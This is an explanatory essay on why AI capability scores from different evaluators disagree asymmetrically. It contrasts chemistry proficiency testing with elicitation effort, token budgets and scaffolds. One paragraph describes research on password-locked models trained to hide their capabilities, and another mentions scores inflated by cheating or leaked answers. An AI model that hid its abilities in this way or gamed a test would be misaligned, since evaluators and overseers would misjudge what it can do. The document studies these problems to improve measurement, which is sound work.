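# Why elicitation effort makes disagreement between AI evaluators asymmetric

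## How laboratories are compared, and what an AI capability score is

AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models and report scores for what the models can do. Some are the companies that built the models; others are independent companies, non-profits or government institutes. Businesses and governments use the scores to decide how to adopt AI, and some governments also use them to look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking. When two evaluators report different scores for the same model, readers have to decide what the difference means.

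Analytical chemists compare laboratories using proficiency tests, in which a result that is too high counts against a laboratory as much as one that is too low. An AI capability score depends partly on elicitation, the work an evaluator does after a model's training to draw out what it can do. A low score may therefore mean only that the evaluator drew out less, which is a reason to doubt that high and low scores should be treated the same way for AI models.

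### How a proficiency test works

In a proficiency test, many laboratories measure the same item, and an organiser scores each laboratory against a common value. *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), usually cited as ISO 13528, defines proficiency testing as the evaluation of participants against criteria fixed beforehand, using comparisons between laboratories. It provides the statistical methods for ISO/IEC 17043, the standard that sets out what organisers of proficiency tests must do.

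*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) sets out the steps of a single round for chemistry. The organiser prepares a batch of material, checks that it is uniform and stable enough for every laboratory to receive the same thing, and sends out portions. The laboratories measure them with their routine methods, since a method adapted for the test would reveal little about the results that customers get. They report by a deadline and may not correct or withdraw a result afterwards, because the test covers calculating and reporting as well as measuring. The organiser discloses the value it takes as correct only after the deadline. It then scores the results, tells each laboratory how it did and offers advice to those that did badly.

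The National Measurement Institute's *AQA 25-13 Trace Elements and Solids in Sea and River Water* (2026) reports on one such round, the Australian institute's 36th for metals in water. On 29 September 2025, the institute sent samples of river water and seawater to 22 laboratories and instructed them to analyse the samples by their normal method and report the results as they would to a client. The laboratories had until 24 October, a week longer than planned because some were short of staff. They received their scores on 31 October.

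The scores all depend on the assigned value, which is the figure the organiser takes as correct. One way to set it is to add a known amount of lead to water that contains none. Another is to have a reference laboratory, or a small group of expert laboratories, measure the material with special care, which can be expensive. The organiser can also use the consensus of the participants' results, usually a robust average, which a few extreme results barely change.

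The Australian institute based its assigned values on the consensus of the laboratories' results, after discarding any below 50% or above 150% of the robust average. For lead in river water this gave 1.58 micrograms per litre (µg/L), close to the 1.62 µg/L the institute calculated from the lead it had added. For phosphorus in seawater, seven laboratories reported results ranging from 18 to 112 µg/L, while the concentration expected from the sample's preparation was about 90 µg/L. The institute judged these results too variable to yield an assigned value and scored no laboratory on phosphorus.

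### The z score

The usual score is the z score. If x is a laboratory's result, then

z = (x − assigned value) / standard deviation for assessment.

The standard deviation for assessment expresses how much error is tolerable. In the protocol of Thompson and colleagues, the organiser chooses it in advance to suit the measurements' intended use, rather than calculating it from the scatter of the results in the round. The choice weighs the cost of more careful analysis against the cost of wrong decisions. A cargo of scrap containing gold calls for a smaller figure than most environmental samples do. *Table of assigned values* (2025), from the Austrian environment agency Umweltbundesamt, lists an assigned value of 17.7 µg/L for lead in one water sample and a standard deviation of 1.77 µg/L, a tenth of that value.

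By convention, a z score between −2 and +2 is acceptable. A score with an absolute value between 2 and 3 is questionable, and at 3 or above the laboratory should find the cause and correct it.

Suppose that the assigned value for lead in a water sample is 10.0 µg/L and the standard deviation for assessment is 0.5 µg/L. A laboratory that reports 9.1 scores (9.1 − 10.0) / 0.5 = −1.8. One that reports 10.9 scores (10.9 − 10.0) / 0.5 = +1.8. The sign shows the direction of the error, but the organiser judges only its size, so both laboratories receive the same verdict. Both results are acceptable because they fall within the passing range of 9.0 to 11.0. A result of 8.5 or lower, or 11.5 or higher, would call for action.

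Laboratories in the Australian round made errors in both directions. The assigned value for lead was 1.58. One laboratory reported 2 and scored +2.66, while another reported 1 and scored −3.67. The second score was worse only because 1 is farther from 1.58 than 2 is. Both laboratories reported whole numbers, and the National Measurement Institute names rounding and too few significant figures as the main cause of unacceptable results in the round. Rounding can push a result up or down. Of the 599 scored results, 93% had scores between −2 and +2.

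The limits of 2 and 3 come from the normal distribution, the bell curve. If a laboratory's errors had exactly the permitted spread and no bias, about 1 score in 20 would fall outside ±2 and about 3 in 1,000 outside ±3. A score outside the limits is better evidence of bad work than a score inside them is of good work. Thompson (2016), in *z-Scores and other scores in chemical proficiency testing*, calculated that a laboratory whose errors had twice the permitted spread would still score within ±2 about two times in three. A laboratory with the right spread but a constant bias of one standard deviation would do so 83% of the time.

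### The error model behind the symmetry

Equal treatment of high and low results rests on a model of where results come from. In ISO 13528 the basic model for a single result is

result = true value + error,

where the error may be positive or negative. A dirty flask can add lead to a sample, lead can stick to the walls of a bottle, and a badly calibrated instrument can read high or low. The formula alone does not make the two directions equal, and the standard leaves room for different distributions of the error. The symmetry enters with the usual choice, a normal distribution centred on zero, sometimes mixed with a wider one to allow for blunders. Under that choice an error of +0.9 is exactly as likely as one of −0.9, so a deviation of a given size is equally strong evidence of trouble whichever way it points. The same assumption helps to justify consensus values, because errors that fall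 on both sides tend to cancel in an average.

The model has a further consequence when there are only two laboratories and no assigned value. Subtract one result from the other and the true value drops out:

result A − result B = error A − error B.

If A reports 10.9 and B reports 9.1, A may be 1.8 too high, B may be 1.8 too low, or the error may be split evenly between them. Under this model, if the laboratories are equally good, there is no reason to trust the higher figure over the lower, and the sensible estimate is the midpoint, 10.0.

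### How an AI capability score comes about

An AI capability score is usually a success rate, the share of a set of tasks that a model solves. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published working definitions of the terms used in this kind of testing. A task is a single test with defined inputs and a success criterion, and a trial is one attempt at a task. A grader is the logic that scores a trial, and a transcript is the complete record of the trial, including the model's reasoning and tool use.

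Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes one such evaluation. Epoch AI is a research organisation, and FrontierMath is its benchmark (a standard set of tasks) of difficult mathematics problems, developed with funding from OpenAI. Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch AI reports scores on the other 41, so each additional problem solved raises a model's score by about 2.4 percentage points.

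The model receives each problem inside a prompt, the text containing its instructions. Epoch AI's prompt explains the rules, describes the tools and gives some advice on method. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. Here the scaffold executes any Python code the model writes, for up to 30 seconds at a time, and returns the output. The model can then think further and write more code.

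This continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the number of tokens it may use on one attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI sets the budget at 1,000,000 tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer with its next message. If it passes the 1,000,000 limit without submitting, it gets no credit for that problem.

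The number of attempts matters because a model's output varies from one run to the next. An evaluator that runs every task five times can report the average success rate or the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt. The second figure is usually higher than the first and never lower.

The grader comes last. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns zero. This makes grading quick, but it is accurate only if the problems and their stored answers are correct. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revised benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

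### What elicitation means

An evaluator has to choose nearly every one of these settings, and some choices get more out of a model than others. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, describes elicitation as the attempt to unlock or enhance a trained model's latent abilities, so that testers do not underestimate what skilled or malicious users could do with it. The institute calls the work part science and part craft. The main techniques, with an example of each, are these:

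- Better prompts. Epoch AI's prompt advises the model to begin with a high-level plan and to check its answer before submitting.
- Tools. A model with a Python interpreter can count how many numbers below a million have some property, where a model without one would have to reason its way to the total.
- Repeated attempts. The evaluator collects 64 answers to the same problem and takes the most common one. OpenAI (2025) showed majority votes of this kind when it released its model o3-mini.
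- A more elaborate scaffold. When a program crashes, the scaffold returns the error message to the model, asks for a repair and keeps a list of what has already failed.
- Several copies of the model. One copy writes a proof and another looks for mistakes in it.
- A larger budget. The evaluator doubles the token limit, and a model that used to run out halfway through a long calculation can now finish it.
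- Fine-tuning, which is a further round of training. The evaluator trains the model on a few hundred solved problems similar to the test, and a model that knew the mathematics but kept submitting answers in the wrong format learns the right one.

The same model can get quite different scores within one organisation depending only on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-engineering tasks, OpenAI reported 39% for o3-mini with a publicly available scaffold and 61% with an internal one built to elicit as much capability as possible. Both runs used the same model, reasoning setting and 477 tasks. Both figures can be correct, because each measures the model together with a particular procedure.

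There is no settled standard for how much elicitation an evaluator should do. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST requested comments on draft guidance by the end of March 2026 and described consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance for third-party evaluators that covers elicitation among other topics. Meanwhile, evaluators choose their own procedures and publish scores that readers will compare.

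In January 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved over 32% of the problems in the version of FrontierMath current at the time. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, found 11% for the same model. A z score could show how far apart the two results are, but not whether either organisation had made an error, or which one.

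## Why a success says more about capability than a failure

Two chemical laboratories that reported 32 and 11 µg/L of lead in the same water would give a reader no reason to prefer the higher figure. OpenAI's 32% and Epoch AI's 11% for o3-mini may be a different matter. A model can fail a problem for reasons that have nothing to do with its ability, such as a confusing prompt or a tight token limit, whereas few accidents will make it solve a hard problem that is beyond it. The argument for trusting the higher score has three premises:

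1. A valid success shows that the model can do the task. A success is valid if the record of the attempt shows that the model did the intended work under the permitted conditions.
2. A failure shows only that the procedure in use did not produce a success. Another prompt, tool or budget might have done so.
3. Evaluators differ in how many procedures they try and in how much they spend.

Therefore, when two evaluators report valid results for the same model and tasks, the higher result is closer to the model's capability. But each premise needs qualifying, and the conclusion holds for only one of the quantities that a score might be used to estimate.

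### Three quantities a score can estimate

Capability within a budget is the highest success rate the model would reach on a set of tasks under any permitted procedure that stays within a stated budget. A fixed-protocol score is the success rate under one fully specified procedure, whether or not a better one exists. Typical performance in use is the average success rate that real users get with their own prompts, tools and patience.

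Suppose only three procedures exist for some model, all within the budget. A bare prompt gets 30% of the tasks right, a prompt with a Python tool gets 45%, and an elaborate scaffold gets 52%. Capability within the budget is 52%. If the protocol specifies the bare prompt, the fixed-protocol score is 30%. If 70% of users rely on the bare prompt and the rest add the tool, typical performance is 34.5%. If an evaluator reports 45%, that figure is 7 points below capability, 15 points above the fixed-protocol score and 10.5 points above typical performance.

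When the target is capability, the choice of procedure can make a score too low but not too high, because capability is defined by the best permitted procedure. Estimates of the other two quantities, performance under a fixed protocol and typical performance, can be wrong in either direction. If two evaluators follow the same fixed protocol and get different scores, the higher one may have allowed too many tokens by mistake, or the lower one may have a software bug. An evaluator estimating typical performance can get too high a score by writing better prompts than ordinary users do, or too low a score by writing worse ones.

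Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) makes a similar distinction. Evaluators should always apply the same scoring rules to every model they compare. They should also keep prompts and settings the same when testing how a particular prompt works, but not necessarily when testing what each model can do. A model's results with an unsuitable prompt reveal little about what it could do with a good one.

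It is often unclear what a published score measures. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is really a claim about a testing configuration, and that such claims are typical of the literature. Many scores labeled as capability are therefore fixed-protocol scores, and a reader cannot assume that the higher of two is the better measurement.

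### The four terms of a score

For capability within a budget, a simple model of the score is

score = capability − shortfall + inflation + noise.

Shortfall is how much incomplete elicitation lowers the score. Inflation is how much the score rises from successes that do not show the capability, for instance because the model cheated or had seen the answers. Neither can be negative. Noise is the variation between runs, which can be positive or negative and averages zero.

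For two evaluators, A and B, capability drops out of the difference, just as the true value does for two laboratories:

score A − score B = (shortfall B − shortfall A) + (inflation A − inflation B) + (noise A − noise B).

The argument for the higher score puts a condition on each term:

- Capability must be the same number for both evaluators, which means the same version of the model, the same tasks, the same permitted procedures and the same budget.
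- Shortfall can be of any size, and nobody needs to know it.
- Inflation must be zero, or the evaluators must have found and removed it by checking the records.
- Noise must be small compared with the gap between the scores.

Under these conditions both scores lie at or below capability, apart from a little noise, so the higher score is closer to it. Suppose capability is 60% and A and B fall short by 10 and 25 points, so they report 50% and 35%. The midpoint, which was the sensible estimate for two equally good laboratories, is 42.5%. That is 17.5 points too low, while A's score is only 10 points too low. But if leaked answers had added 40 points to A's score, A would have reported 90%, and B's 35% would have been closer to the true capability.

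Noise matters more as the number of evaluators grows, because the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. If ten evaluators all had zero shortfall and their scores varied only from normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would on average be 4.6 points above capability. A gap of two or three points between such evaluators would come from noise, not from a difference in elicitation.

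Most AI evaluations use a different model, usually without stating it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what capability is, and that evaluators should state theirs. Evaluators who average the results over all questions implicitly adopt classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It has the same form as the laboratories' error model, with an error that averages zero and does not depend on ability. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems systematically violate this assumption, and they propose extra terms for the phrasing of the question, settings such as the randomness of the model's output, and context such as the model's standing instructions.

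Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of phrasing average zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, so a model's capability is its average performance over those phrasings. A phrasing that happens to suit the model then gives a score that is too high. If capability is instead the maximum over permitted procedures, the same phrasing gives a better measurement, because the score falls less far below that maximum. Shortfalls are never negative, so they cannot average zero unless they are all zero. Jo and Wilson say that results based on different theories of capability cannot be compared, but they do not say that one theory is correct. Two evaluators who disagree about a model may really disagree about whether capability is an average or a maximum.

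### Why a maximum cannot fall

In symbols, capability within a budget b is

C(b) = the maximum of s(p) over all permitted procedures p that cost no more than b,

where s(p) is the model's success rate under procedure p. Adding a procedure to the permitted ones cannot lower C(b), because all the old procedures are still available. An extra runner in a race cannot make the winning time slower. Raising the budget cannot lower C(b) either, since every procedure that was affordable before remains affordable.

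A run that uses more compute can still score lower than one that uses less. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites earlier work in which longer runs hurt performance. With more time, a model might, for example, replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose a run with 1 million tokens solves 40% of the tasks and a run with 10 million solves 35%. The model's capability within 10 million tokens is still at least 40%, because an evaluator with that budget can stop at 1 million.

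An evaluator measuring capability should therefore report its best procedure rather than its most expensive one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, likewise advised in its March 2024 example guidelines for elicitation that an evaluator with several versions of a model or scaffold should use the one that performs best.

If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the test tasks and reports the best result, some of the winning prompt's advantage is probably luck or a good fit to those particular tasks. The guidance from NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to develop their procedure on separate tasks, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

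Because capability cannot fall as the budget grows, a valid result sets a minimum for capability at larger budgets but not at smaller ones. If a model solves 40% of the tasks with 1 million tokens, its capability at 50 million is at least 40%. But a model that solves 70% with 50 million tokens might solve almost nothing with 1 million. If A got a higher score than B by using a bigger budget, A's score is closer than B's to the model's capability at that budget, but it does not show that B underestimated capability at the smaller one.

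Evaluators do not always state their budgets in comparable units. The UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, an AI security company, each tested whether models could make use of larger budgets on its own cybersecurity tasks. The institute allowed 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A turn can use a few hundred tokens or many thousands, so an outsider cannot tell from these limits alone which evaluator made more effort.

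### How much one result proves

Whether a success is stronger evidence about capability than a failure depends on the probabilities of slipping and guessing. In a family of educational testing models that Jo and Wilson describe, the slip probability is the chance that someone who has the skills for a question still gets it wrong, and the guess probability is the chance that someone without the skills gets it right. For an AI model, it is natural to count failures caused by poor elicitation as slips.

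Take the odds that the model has the ability, meaning the chance that it does divided by the chance that it does not. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies these odds by

(1 − slip) / guess,

and a failure multiplies them by

slip / (1 − guess).

On a difficult open-ended task, the slip probability might be 50% and the guess probability 1%. A success then multiplies the odds by 50, while a failure only cuts them roughly in half. On an easy question with four options, the slip probability might be 5% and the guess probability 25%. A success then multiplies the odds by only 3.8, while a failure divides them by 15. As long as the two probabilities add up to less than 1, a success is the stronger evidence exactly when slips are more likely than guesses. The asymmetry therefore holds for tasks that are hard to elicit and hard to guess, and reverses on an ordinary multiple-choice quiz that needs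 no special elicitation.

Many failures are stronger evidence of safety than one, but the number of trials limits how strong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk. For a benchmark on which the model never succeeds, the ceiling depends on how many roughly independent trials the evaluator can run. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed in 1% of attempts and a safe one never would, so that a single valid success would prove the model dangerous. A hundred failures in a row would divide the odds of danger by only 2.7, because a dangerous model would fail that many times in a row 37% of the time. A thousand failures would divide them by about 23,000.

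That calculation assumes the attempts fail independently, but attempts under one procedure often share a cause of failure. METR gives the example of a bug that cuts off the end of the task instructions, which could make every attempt fail. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that blocks every success, no number of failures can reduce the odds that the model has the capability by more than a factor of 20. Evaluators may learn more from trying a different procedure than from another thousand attempts with the old one.

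Reading the records makes failures more informative. METR separates spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure is unrelated to the underlying ability and easy to fix, such as a refusal on ethical grounds or an unchecked answer submitted with most of the token budget left. METR's guidelines let the evaluator fix the fault and rerun the task, or even count the attempt as a success. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.

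A well-documented failure can therefore show more than that one procedure did not work. If a model misunderstands the same concept under every prompt and scaffold, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability. The evidence is not conclusive, because METR's "real" failures include some that a better scaffold would prevent, though building it would be laborious. METR also described its recommendations as somewhat informed guesses, and had not yet tested whether the types of failure behave as it expected.

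### What counts as the model's own success

The premise that a valid success shows ability also needs refining, since a model can produce a right answer without having the ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model counts as trying when its output is best explained as aimed at the task, which does not require intentions in the human sense.

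They suggest a behavioural test of whether a model is trying to do a task. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the "+" sign. If a model is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34, its answer is correct. But it would still answer 57 if the numbers changed, so it was not adding.

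Much of this account supports the asymmetry. A model needs to succeed under only one suitable set of conditions to have an ability, so a failure under another set does not show that it lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in a badly lit room. They also hold that a fair comparison between models should look for the conditions under which each one does best, even if those conditions differ. But the account requires the success to be reliable and not a coincidence, and a single correct answer may not meet either requirement.

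Repeated guessing is a simple way for a model to succeed by coincidence. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. If it gets ten independent guesses, and feedback stops the run at the first correct one, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. A model that remembers which options the feedback has ruled out needs at most four guesses. Even without that memory, a success multiplies the odds of real ability by no more than 1 / 0.94, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of ability.

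McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one version, they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in another, only that its answer had been saved. They used Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, without its multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could have answered by elimination. But feedback does not always make a success invalid. Someone who attacks a computer usually finds out at once whether the attack has worked, so a test without feedback might understate what an attacker could do with the model. Evaluators therefore have to state whether the permitted conditions include feedback.

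When a scaffold holds part of the answer, it can be unclear whether an evaluation has measured the model's ability or the scaffold's. A model that repeats a solution given in its prompt fails Harding and Sharadin's test, because it is copying. Other cases are harder to judge, such as a cybersecurity scaffold with a library of ready-made attacks from which the model only has to choose. Together they can break into the target, but the model alone may know little about how to do so.

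Harding and Sharadin usually treat the scaffold as part of the background conditions. They add that a feature fixed across all evaluations can sensibly count as part of the model, and that a sufficiently complex scaffold amounts to a new model. METR's guidelines draw a more practical boundary by letting evaluators supply general information that would help on any task, such as the current date or how the tools work. Under these guidelines, a failure is real if the model fails because it lacks a task-specific hint.

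An evaluator can also run the same scaffold with a much weaker model. If the weak model solves nearly as many tasks, most of the successes are probably due to the scaffold. This matters a great deal to a buyer comparing two models, but a government worried about attacks may care little whether the knowledge is in the model or in a library that any attacker could assemble.

Results from fine-tuning are even harder to interpret, because training can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already had. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as a different model, but they accept its success as indirect evidence about the original if the extra training used very little computing power compared with the original training. The amount of computing power needed might also be a measure of how difficult the ability is to elicit.

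*The Elicitation Game* reports a test in which the researchers knew the language models had the capabilities they were looking for. They had trained the models to reveal those capabilities only when given a password, and then tried to draw them out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt worked reasonably well, as did writing the opening words of the model's answer for it. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals as it runs, was not effective.

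With an ordinary model, nobody knows beforehand which abilities are hidden. If a model solves chemistry problems after training on 300 similar ones, it may have learned some chemistry or only the required format. To check, an evaluator could instead train the original model on solved history questions in the same format. If its chemistry score rises just as much, the chemistry training probably revealed an ability the model already had. This distinction matters little when a malicious user could afford the same training. In that case, the evaluation should allow fine-tuning and include its cost in the budget, whether it teaches an ability or reveals one.

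Solving a task once in a hundred attempts shows that the success rate is above zero, but little more. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that produces text at random. It could eventually produce any answer, but it would be odd to credit it with the ability to do the tasks it happened to complete. They also note that the required reliability depends on the stakes, since even rare successes may be too many for some harmful abilities.

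How much a user can get from a model depends heavily on how many attempts they can afford and whether they can check the answers. If the true success rate is 1%, one attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, while a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. The user can benefit from that success if it is easy to recognise, as it is when an attack gets into a computer system. A hundred recipes for a new chemical, one of which works, are worth much less to someone who cannot test them all. The share of tasks solved in at least one of many attempts therefore measures capability only for users who can tell which attempt was right.

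### Who sets the budget

Capability within a budget is undefined until someone chooses the budget and the permitted procedures. Official texts tend to choose these by describing who might use or misuse the model. METR's guidelines, for instance, target the capabilities that someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work on the model. A thief could fine-tune a stolen model, and the many users of a widely available one will together try a great variety of prompts.

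The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). The chapter applies to developers that have signed it and whose models could pose large-scale risks. Appendix 3 requires their evaluations to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk of drawing out too little of a model's capability. Its examples of how to do this are fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changes to scaffolds, tools and computing power.

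The code sets two minimum levels of elicitation. Elicitation must match the abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk, and it must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. A developer that expects customers to connect its model to a web browser must also test it with one.

Appendix 3 also sets out at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and calls for enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Evaluators must have engineering support to find bugs and refusals that might artificially lower the estimate of capability. The code also guards against scores that are too high, because its internal validity requirement covers measures such as keeping test questions out of the training data.

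The code does not specify how much a misuse actor could spend on elicitation. Its glossary describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million, but this description defines the attackers against whom developers must secure their models. Two evaluators could therefore follow the rules on elicitation in good faith and choose budgets that differ by a factor of ten.

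Developers' own frameworks for managing severe risks also leave the amount of elicitation effort open. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), evaluations under these frameworks are meant to elicit the model's full capabilities, but that goal doesn't specify a budget. A later version quotes Meta's framework, under which evaluations also consider abilities, such as automated AI research, that might make further enhancements possible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 such documents against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. They concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

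The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives examples of changes that developers have reported making to computing power at test time. They include flexible token limits in cybersecurity evaluations and, in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, credit for a task if any of five attempts succeeds.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, because finding none is reassuring only if attackers would find none either. To be better, evaluators might need models or tools that attackers lack. Once a model's weights (the numbers set by training) are public or stolen, attackers are in essentially the same position as evaluators.

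A smaller budget is sometimes the right one, even for misuse. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets show what people with little money could do. A model that can help with an attack for $10 may pose a different problem from one that needs $100,000.

NAAIMES states that elicitation aims to bring out a model's abilities to the level relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which is not always the upper limit. For a customer-service application, the prompts and tasks should resemble ordinary use. An evaluator of such an application might report 60% for a model that scores 80% with an elaborate scaffold and a hundred times the budget, and neither result would be a reason to doubt the other.

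## How far elicitation moves scores

The argument for favoring the higher score holds for shortfalls of any size, but it matters in practice only if they are large. If evaluators usually fell short by a point or two, noise would hide the difference, and readers could treat AI evaluators much as they treat chemical laboratories. Researchers can't observe a shortfall directly, because nobody knows a model's true capability, but they can increase the effort and record how far the score rises. If a model scores 40% with the usual budget and 52% with a larger one, then, noise aside, the 40% was at least 12 points below what the model can do with the larger budget.

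### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The broadest evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. These were FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a second model grades against physicians' criteria).

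The researchers also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity tests, which bring the total to 12 models. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model typically has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network.

McFadyen and colleagues made three changes that gave models more opportunity than usual to solve each task. First, they raised token budgets to between 5 and 30 million per run, and to 50 and 100 million in the cybersecurity tests. They say the budgets for the five main benchmarks were 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. Second, they used context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the early part of a long run with the model's own summary, so the model can keep working when the full run is too long for it to take in at once. Third, they let models submit answers repeatedly,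 but ended a run if three answers in a row were equivalent. On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. The cybersecurity tests had five runs per task, all with feedback.

A run counts as a success once the model gives a correct answer, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so the success rate cannot fall as runs continue. Counting only the first or last answer in runs without feedback lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse.

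The table shows the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues report, in percentage points. The first gain comes from raising the budget above the largest in common use, and the second from allowing more than one answer.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
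| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. It is based on 12 problems, so each additional problem solved adds 8.3 points to a run's score, and the newer models' training data may have included some of the problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it.

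On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Almost every run ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and hardly any reached the 10-million-token limit, so the token budget did not limit the scores. McFadyen and colleagues leave open whether the cause was a lack of medical knowledge, the grading or an unsuitable scaffold.

The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting point. Published budgets for SWE-Bench Pro range from about 473,000 to 16 million tokens, and the table starts from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Two evaluators could therefore follow published practice on SWE-Bench Pro and still get widely different scores, though they would probably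 agree if both allowed more than 16 million tokens.

The number of answers a model may submit can affect its score more than the token limit does. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large token limit added 0.3 points, but allowing repeated answers added 14.4. An evaluator that accepts only one answer therefore has a large shortfall in its measured score if the permitted procedures include resubmission.

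McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones on the same total budget. Using the shorter runs raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median. Fresh attempts therefore improve HealthBench scores even though longer runs don't, at least for a user who can pick the best of ten answers. The gain was only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and some of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

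All these gains came from one simple scaffold, and the researchers regard them as a conservative lower bound on what more computing power can achieve.

### Long cybersecurity tasks

Token budget has its largest and most consistent effects in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, describes parallel tests by AISI and the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator that stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve these tasks.

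The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That would be about 5.4 points per doubling, so an evaluator with four times another's budget would report a score about 11 points higher. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

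Evaluators often convert a model's success rates into a time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do. AISI uses the 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million. An evaluator who used only the lower limit would therefore have reported a time horizon about one-seventh as long for the same models.

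The gap also grows with newer models. AISI found that, for models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Older models often got stuck and wasted the extra tokens. An evaluator that keeps the same token budget from year to year may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last.

The samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the effect came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

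### Scaffolds, providers and machines

Two evaluators with equal token budgets can still get different scores if they use different scaffolds. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking.

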